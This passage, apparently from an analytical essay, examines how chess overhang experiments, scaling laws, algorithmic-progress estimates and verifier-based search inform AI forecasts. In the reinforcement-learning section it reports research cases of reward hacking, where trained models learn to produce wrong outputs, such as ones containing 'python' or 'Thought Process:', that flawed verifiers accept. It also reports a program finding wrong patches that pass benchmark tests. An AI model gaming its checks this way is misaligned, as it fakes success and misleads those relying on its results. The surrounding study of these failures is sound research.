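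The size of the overhang depends on the old system chosen for comparison. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes, while Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of 2850 with about 80,000 nodes. Deep Blue's count is more than 400,000 times larger, a ratio far beyond Hippke's estimate. But Deep Blue was an expensive machine built for speed, which is why Christiano wanted both engines to run on typical computers of their time. Deep Blue's rating also comes from games against humans, so the two systems may not have been equally strong.

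Hippke did not run Stockfish on a real 486, and he kept the memory at its modern size, which he warned may be unrealistic for very old computers. Memory may make little difference to a conventional engine, but neural networks need more of it. He found that Leela Chess Zero lost more strength than Stockfish 8 on slow processors, and that some old computers might be unable to run a large network. A commenter on Christiano's proposal claimed that even Stockfish's small network needs more memory than a 1997 computer had. If so, Stockfish 13 could not have run on the Pentium for which its rating is missing.

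### Training compute inside the software

Even if the old computer could run the network, it could not have trained it. Another commenter on the proposal gave an example from Go. On a single processor core, with one playout per move, KataGo reaches a strong amateur rank that older programs can't reach on large clusters. In a swap experiment, all of that advantage counts as software, but it also required much better hardware, because KataGo's network took years of processor time to train.

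Christiano anticipated this and wanted to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned heuristics if producing them took more compute than the old engine's developers could have afforded. In the discussion, he suggested using a version of Stockfish from before it adopted the neural network. Hippke switched off the books and tables but used Stockfish 13, which includes the network.

The effect on the Rebel match is probably modest. Stockfish gained about 130 Elo in the release that introduced the network, and subtracting all of that from Stockfish 13's lead of 941 would still leave more than 800. In Go, where the strongest programs depend much more on trained networks, the same correction could remove most of the software share.

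Using an older Stockfish would not completely solve the problem, because its developers also tuned its hand-written evaluator by playing test games on modern computers. A stricter experiment would limit the developers to the compute that Rebel's author had in the 1990s. Any strength that came from more testing or training would then count as a hardware gain, even though users receive it as a better program.

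## How scaling-law forecasts count better algorithms

Nobody can repeat the chess experiment with the largest language models, because training old and new designs at every budget would cost too much. Forecasters instead fit a formula to models that share one training method, then add an allowance for better methods. The forecast depends heavily on that allowance, which is much harder to measure than compute.

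### The loss formula

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers measure its errors with the loss, the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.69 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7%, and a loss of 2.39 to about 9%.

The best-known formula for the loss comes from a 2022 DeepMind study that introduced a model called Chinchilla. With the constants given in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, it is

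loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since text is never fully predictable. The other two shrink as the network and the training text grow.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training compute is T = 6 × N × D. With a fixed budget, a larger network therefore has to learn from less text. If the developer chooses the best balance, the formula reduces to

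loss − 1.69 = (5.4 × 10^19 / T)^0.154.

With 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, the best network has about 490 million parameters, trains on 18 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 2.69. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.39, and a hundred times lowers it to 2.18. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the part of the loss above 1.69, so halving that part takes about 90 times the compute.

Only N and D vary in this formula. The architecture, the quality of the text and the training method also affect the loss, but their effects are included in the five constants. If developers change any of these three factors, they need to fit the constants again. The formula predicts only loss, so a forecaster also needs a way to estimate useful capability from loss.

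### Effective compute

The simplest way to allow for better methods is to multiply training compute, T, by a factor A, which equals 1 at some reference date. If new methods reach the same performance with a third of the compute, A is 3. The forecaster then replaces T in the old formula with effective compute, A × T.

In a typical example, *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase in effective compute per year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of that growth.

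Forecasters can count chips and dollars, but they have to infer A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual method to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. If, without better methods, capability would be proportional to compute (T), then capability is A × T, and dividing it by T gives A. As a residual, A includes new algorithms, but also cleaner data, extra training that the compute figure omits, and any rise in test scores unrelated to ability.

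### How fast A grows

In the historical chess data, hardware and software improved together, so a fitted line could not separate their effects. Data on language models have the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to get around it by comparing models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe.

The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, first used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. Each benchmark has an estimated difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

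They then modelled capability as

capability = k × ln T + b,

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, with four models in each. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model whose training compute was known. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

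This estimate is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies that A grows fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies about twentyfold. The researchers found no explanation for the low k and gave an overall range of 1 to 50. The central estimate also rose from 6 to 9 when they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones.

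*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon estimated by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half of the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. Horizons across the industry grew faster than this relationship would predict from compute alone, and the remaining growth implies that A grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of about 2 to 37.

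The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently, and finds that the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

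| Estimate | What it measures | Annual growth in A |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5× (2–37×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks, models with the best methods | 9× (3–40×) |
| MIRI | Catch-up to existing capabilities | 16–60× |

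If effective compute were exactly A × T, measuring progress by catching up or by advancing the frontier would give the same rate, because A would multiply every budget equally. Some of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from what each study counts. The lowest estimate covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI also includes post-training, the later phase that makes the model more useful for particular tasks.

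Critics in the discussion of MIRI's post argued that its figures were too high. Developers may increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, test questions can leak into training data, and more of the later models are trained to reason. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which uses extra inference compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The MIRI post's author replied that a new training method is exactly what algorithmic progress means. That seems fair, but a forecaster who includes this gain in A must also account for the inference compute it requires. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the benchmark study, agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

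After five years, a forecast that assumes growth of 9 times a year gives 243 times as much effective compute as one that assumes 3 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates of the annual rate by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, so "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for it. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the pre-training text may be a one-time gain, while developers can probably keep producing more post-training data. If so, some sources of past growth in A will probably last longer than others.

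### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that A is the same for small and large developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this assumption by training models with old and new methods. For each amount of compute used with the old method, they measured how much less the new method needed to reach the same loss. This is the same exchange rate as in the chess evaluator comparisons, with training compute in place of nodes.

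The team started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Normalising the network's internal values before each main step of the computation instead of after it reduced compute by a factor of 1.87, while a newer kind of normalisation reduced it by a factor of only 1.09. Different schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, made a difference of less than 5%.

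These factors cannot simply be multiplied. When the researchers reverted four components together, they expected a combined factor of 3.55 but measured only 1.33. Their suggested analogy is a Model T engine in a modern car, which may work worse there than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. The product of KataGo's separate savings in Go may be too high for the same reason.

The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of network for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. In small training runs, all the tested changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Allowing for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time raises the factor to about 76. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023, almost 300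 times as large.

Most of the missing factor could come from gains that grow with compute. The researchers trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, then fitted a power law to each. The loss above a floor of 1.9 fell with compute T as T^(−0.093) for transformers and T^(−0.067) for LSTMs. To match an LSTM trained with compute T, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to T^(0.067/0.093), or T^0.72. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, grows as T^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

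The newer components, by contrast, barely changed the slope: the transformer's exponent was 0.089 with the older ones and 0.093 with the newer ones. Switching to a newer method of adjusting the parameters during training also barely changed the slope, so its gain stayed roughly constant.

Balancing parameters and data better produced another gain that depends on scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks. The Chinchilla study found that network size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the older rule gives a network of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. By that formula, the better balance reaches the older design's loss with 3.7 times less compute. The saving grows with the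 budget, but nobody knows how many developers followed the older rule.

The researchers used that budget to represent 2023. Extrapolated to it, the compute savings are a factor of 352 from switching from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 from better balancing, and 2.6 from the gains that do not depend on scale. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 3,360, or growth in A of 2.1 times a year since 2012. The two scale-dependent gains account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about a factor of 20 over the period, which is less than the improvement in hardware.

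The total of 3,360 is very uncertain, because the experiments used around 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP and the 2023 budget is at least 100,000 times larger. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, gives a total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, depending on the direction of the change. The researchers also acknowledge that more careful tuning of LSTMs at every size might have narrowed the gap. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that an independent team at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion from past research and its own small experiments, finding that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

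Gains that grow with compute should make catch-up progress slower than frontier progress, because a developer who uses better methods to catch up needs less compute. MIRI's estimate for catch-up progress is higher than most estimates for the frontier, so scale dependence does not explain the difference. Recent gains from post-training, which the MIT experiments did not include, may partly explain it.

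Scale dependence also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. Suppose developers train the same transformer design, which uses only part of the network for each token, with more compute every year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress measured against that model is zero. A forecaster who treats the 63% as a rate of invention and multiplies it by the growth in compute would expect progress from better methods when the methods have not changed.

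Developers can also miss a valuable method if they test it only in small experiments. A change that makes small models worse may improve large ones, much as a slow chess evaluator improves play only when the program can search enough nodes. Developers may therefore need large training runs both to find the best methods and to benefit from them.

### If compute stops growing

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats these findings as only weak evidence against predicting algorithmic progress from past rates. Like the line fitted to chess ratings, a forecast based on past rates may work well until compute and algorithms stop improving together.

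In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show how it could then go wrong by comparing two equations for capability, C:

standard model: C = A × T

alternative: C = min(A, T) × T.

The alternative uses whichever of A and T is smaller, so better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. The researchers present this as an extreme case. While A is below T, the two equations give the same result. Once A exceeds T, capability in the alternative stays at T² until compute grows.

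Suppose A and T both start at 1. Compute grows fourfold a year for three years and then stops, while A triples every year for six years:

| Year | T | A | Standard model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| 4 | 64 | 81 | 5,184 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 64 | 243 | 15,552 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 46,656 | 4,096 |

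A forecaster with data only up to year three could not tell the models apart, however accurate the measurements. By year six, the standard model's forecast is more than eleven times the alternative's. If compute had kept growing fourfold, capability would have reached 2,985,984 in both models. The halt therefore reduces capability by a factor of 64 in the standard model and 729 in the alternative.

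Cunningham and colleagues write that the MIT study shows "conclusively" that the standard equation is wrong. That seems too strong for experiments on such small models, but the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers is hard to reconcile with a single value of A for every budget.

They also offer a reason why progress might continue without more compute. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. A developer who expects a much larger budget next year has little reason to look for the best way to use a small one. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to get better results from a fixed budget, as university groups with limited resources already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. How well it would work is not yet known, because the compute used for the largest models has kept growing.

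The choice of equation also affects the paper's main calculation, which tests whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep accelerating progress without more compute or staff. The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues. They estimate that for progress to keep accelerating, one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and that the recent figure is around 9%. The 15% threshold assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute. In the alternative model, once A overtakes T, better algorithms add nothing to capability, so the feedback loop stops no matter how productive the research becomes.

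### Algorithms that need experiments

Whitfill and colleagues keep the product A × T but link the growth of A to compute differently. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a slowdown in compute can also slow the discovery of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments.

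If X is the compute available for experiments, the model is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to X^λ / A^β. For this rate to stay constant, X^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. In the long run, therefore,

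growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of X,

with both rates on a logarithmic scale. If training compute and experimental compute grow together, effective compute grows in proportion to them. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that the time horizon is a power of effective compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Suppose instead that A grows 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute growth. If annual compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold, halving its logarithmic rate, effective compute grows sevenfold a year instead of fourteenfold. The logarithmic growth rate of effective compute falls by only about 26%, compared with 50% in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

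The researchers applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by the news outlet The Information. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Extrapolating METR's 2019–2025 trend gives a one-month time horizon in 2029, while the forecast adjusted for the slowdown gives it in 2033. The delay grows from four years to seven if the AI has to succeed at 80% of month-long tasks instead of half. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

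The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. The Llama and Qwen data fit this fairly well, but the gain seems to shrink somewhat for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven. This five-year difference depends on evidence from only two model families.

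They also assumed that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a rapid acceleration driven only by AI systems doing research. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference if their number keeps growing at its recent rate. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems could matter more if they could design better experiments or predict the results without running them. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to estimate how well research labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as much compute.

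## Search in language models and the quality of the verifier

Most estimates of effective compute describe training, but a trained language model can also search when it answers a question. The model picks each token partly at random, so it can attempt the same question many times and produce different answers. The simplest kind of search generates multiple answers, scores each one with a verifier and returns one of them. A verifier checks whether an answer is correct, and can be a second language model or, when the answer is a computer program, a set of tests. Generating more answers corresponds to searching more positions in chess, and the verifier corresponds to the chess evaluator.

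### Finding a correct answer

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and its attempts are independent. All k attempts are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 65% for ten attempts and 99.997% for a hundred. Coverage, or pass@k, is the average of this chance over a set of problems, where k is the number of attempts.

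Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The programming model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Coverage often followed the curve exp(a × k^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative, which suggested a scaling law for inference compute. The fit was poorest on a set of formal proofs.

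A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so it can make more attempts with the same total compute. At equal inference compute, Llama-3-8B had higher coverage than the much larger Llama-3-70B on three of four sets of problems. On the fourth, competitive programming, the larger model almost always did better.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it covers separate draws on the same problem but not attempts that build on earlier ones.

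### The limit set by the verifier

A user usually wants one answer, so a correct one among thousands helps only if the verifier can pick it out. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Of the three common methods they tried for choosing the final answer, the one that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% correct.

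To see why the two can differ so much, let t be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Of all the answers the model draws, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. If the system returns a random accepted answer, that answer is correct with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. More attempts bring in correct and wrong acceptances in the same proportion, so they only raise the chance that the verifier accepts something. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of all answers that it accepts, the chance of returning a correct one is

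(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

Suppose a model makes independent attempts at a problem, each with a 10% chance of being correct, and returns the first answer its verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, the chance of returning a correct answer is 51% with up to ten attempts and 66% with up to thirty. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is already 96% at thirty attempts. More attempts cannot raise the chance of returning a correct answer above 67%. If the verifier accepts only 1% of incorrect answers, this limit rises to 91%.

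The limit is much lower on hard problems:

| Share of attempts that are correct (p) | Attempts for 95% coverage | Limit with f = 0.05 | Limit with f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 67% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 15% | 48% |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 2% | 8% |

An accepted answer is therefore least likely to be right on the problems that need the most attempts. To keep the limit at 90% when p = 0.001, f would have to be about one in 10,000. The verifier's false acceptance rate has to fall roughly tenfold for each tenfold drop in p.

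Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this limit in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They used its ordinary tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set to check which accepted programs worked. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, a single attempt by the stronger model GPT-4o was more likely to be correct than an accepted program from a weaker model, so no amount of sampling would let the weaker model catch up.

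They also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program returned. If a correct program scores 1 and a wrong one scores −c, returning an accepted program raises the expected score only if it is correct with probability above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. Since later acceptances come mostly from hard problems, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models, even though the researchers did not penalize compute use.

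### Ranking and step-by-step scoring

Many systems score each answer with a verifier and return the one with the highest score. As the number of attempts grows, the top score comes from a smaller and smaller group of answers, so the limit on accuracy depends on how often answers in that group are correct. Suppose again that p = 0.1, and that 20% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones get the highest possible score. The limit is then 96%. If 5% of wrong answers get that score, the limit falls to 31%, however well the verifier ranks all the others. KataGo made this second kind of error when it assigned high confidence to rings of stones that were doomed.

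Ranking can therefore do better or worse than simple acceptance. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it picked a correct answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for language models acting as judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it did so only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge.

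Without a verifier, a system can also return its most common answer. This works if the correct answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, but extra attempts don't help once it is clear which answer is most common. Brown and colleagues found that majority voting stopped improving at around 100 attempts. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a good scorer can find correct answers that are too rare to win a vote.

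Step-by-step scoring is closer to what a chess program does. The verifier scores partial solutions, and the system continues only from those it accepts. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, a complete attempt is correct with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. If a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 checks only complete solutions, 68% of those it accepts are correct. If it checks every step with the same error rates, 98.6% of accepted steps are correct, as are 87% of the complete solutions.

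Checking each step also takes much less computation. If the system redraws only the rejected step and keeps the accepted ones before it, it generates about 14 steps per accepted solution. If it checks only complete solutions, it generates about 71, because it has to start again from the first step after every rejection. But a step is often harder to judge than a final answer. In this example, step-by-step checking loses its advantage in accuracy if the verifier accepts more than about 14% of wrong steps.

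Real step verifiers, called process reward models, may well be that unreliable. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded reasoning steps, are wrong. In one of those studies, a model trained with rewards from a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in score when the researchers merely rephrased its answers. That result comes from training, which gives a model a long time to adapt to a verifier's weaknesses. A search at answer time can find them only by chance, though a larger search finds them more often.

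### Judges that make the same mistakes

Taking a majority vote among several unreliable judges helps less when they tend to accept the same wrong answers. If nine independent judges each accepted 5% of wrong answers, a majority would accept fewer than one in 10,000. Real judges are far from independent. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, and a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight.

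On those problems, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The share of returned answers that were correct hardly changed. On GPQA, the extra calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 attempts per question, added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate. More calls raise the limit only if they reduce the ratio f/t, which depends on whether most judges make the same mistake.

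Judging also takes compute, so deciding how much compute to give it resembles choosing between a fast and a slow chess evaluator. Snell and colleagues (2024), according to Iyengar, divided inference compute between searching and revising based on how hard each question seemed. Singhi and colleagues (2025) found that the best number of solutions grows as compute to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks on each solution as compute to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

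Such a fixed rule can fail badly in a new setting. When Iyengar counted a judge's verdict as the same amount of compute as an answer, using nine verdicts per answer scored 1.7 points below the best split of compute between answers and verdicts on MATH-500, and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Using one verdict per answer was almost as good as the best split on MATH-500 but scored 2.6 points below it on GPQA. His method measures the model and the verifier on a small set of labelled problems, then calculates the split. It scored within a point of the best split in every setting he tried.

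### Training a model against a verifier

Developers also use verifiers during training, in reinforcement learning. The model draws a group of answers to each problem, and the verifier gives every answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. One widely used method weights each answer by

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

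If the verifier accepts 4 of 16 answers, each accepted answer has a weight of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. As in AlphaZero's training loop, the model learns to produce directly what it previously found by searching. If all 16 answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. With an exact verifier and a probability p = 0.001 that each answer is correct, this happens 98% of the time, so problems that are far too hard contribute very little to training.

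With an imperfect verifier, a correct answer receives an average reward of t and a wrong answer receives f. Learning depends on the difference, t − f. If errors are random, a smaller difference mostly slows training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers t − f to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

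*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives corrections for random verifier errors. One of them replaces the reward r with (r − f)/(t − f), where t and f are the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers. The corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. This correction requires t and f to stay roughly constant.

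They change if the model learns which wrong answers the verifier accepts. In another experiment covered by the survey, the verifier wrongly rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. In one training run with a real language model as judge, 94% of outputs at the end consisted of the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.

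*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two conflicting accounts, one in which reinforcement learning tolerates false acceptances and any cheating comes from the original model, and another in which training amplifies the cheating. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict disappears once we separate random errors from those a model can learn to trigger. Their examples support this, although the Llama collapse shows that random errors can also do harm.

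### How reinforcement learning scales with compute

The largest public study of how this training scales is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), which used more than 400,000 hours of processing on Nvidia GB200 chips. The researchers trained models mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the success rate on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. They fitted the curve

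R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is training compute, R₀ the initial success rate and A the rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. At C_mid the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In one comparison, B was about 2 for the best method, so doubling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 80% of the total gain, the next doubling to 94%, and the one after to 98%. This curve levels off within a few doublings, unlike the scaling laws for pre-training loss.

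The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the success rate at 100,000 hours. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000 hours. From three repeated runs, they estimated the uncertainty in A at about 0.02.

The ceiling A is specific to a model and method. Computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one set-up, but made little difference once the rest of the method was good. Longer answers and larger batches slowed learning at first but led to higher ceilings, so here too small experiments can favour the wrong method. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

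In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps of two runs and extended them to step 350, almost twice the compute. Both fitted the early data very well. After step 200, a model trained only on mathematics followed the simpler law more closely, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but much less reliable for programming and planning.

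The choice of law soon matters as compute grows. At twice C_mid, a levelling curve with B = 2 predicts 80% of the total gain, while a straight line that matches its slope at C_mid predicts 85%. Ordinary noise could hide that difference. At four times C_mid, the straight line predicts 119%, which is impossible if the ceiling is real.

Part of the recent growth in reinforcement learning compute also can't continue at the same rate. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by only about a third. A second tenfold increase would more than triple the total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget.

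Gains from reinforcement learning and from repeated sampling don't simply add up either. Cheng and colleagues often found that training raised the success rate with one attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in 1,024, especially in mathematics. Suppose a model solves one problem half of the time and another 1% of the time. If training changes these rates to 95% and zero, the average success rate rises from about 26% to 48% with one attempt but falls from almost 100% to 50% with 1,024. Training can also improve both measures. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, it raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

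### Forecasts with and without an exact check

In a formal proof, the verifier is a program such as Lean, which checks that every step follows from the rules. If it never accepts a wrong proof, f is zero, and the chance of returning a correct one is 1 − (1 − pt)^k, which rises towards 100% as k grows. Rejecting half of all correct proofs would only about double the attempts needed. A forecaster can therefore use coverage, which is fairly predictable. In Iyengar's tests on mathematics and programming, power laws fitted to 32 attempts per problem predicted coverage at up to 8,192 attempts with an average error of 2.6 percentage points.

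Games also have an exact check, because the rules determine who won, even though the program's evaluator can be badly wrong. Jones's finding that training could replace search at a steady rate in Hex depended on such a check. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, outside language models, an Elo-type rating rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and that the trend can be extended by up to two orders of magnitude.

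Lean can check exactly whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found thousands of possible faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Forecasts of success on formal statements are therefore safer than forecasts about mathematics that someone must first formalize.

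Software tests are incomplete, so they can accept wrong code. In work covered by the same survey, an attacker program was run on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software benchmark. On 28.5% of them, it found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Tests can also reject good work. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 programming problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed the official tests. For programming, a forecaster therefore needs to estimate how often tests accept wrong solutions and how often they reject correct ones, as well as coverage.

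Extrapolating from early results can be inaccurate when a model or an incomplete test judges the answers. In Iyengar's simulations with an imperfect verifier, a power law fitted to the first 32 attempts missed the later success rate by 7.6 points on average, because it kept predicting growth after the success rate had reached its limit. The verifier formula missed by 1.9 points. With real programming tests, the formula's advantage was only about half a point. For systems that pick the highest-scoring software patch, the power law did better. The verifier formula requires good data on the very highest scores, and a short trial contains few of them.

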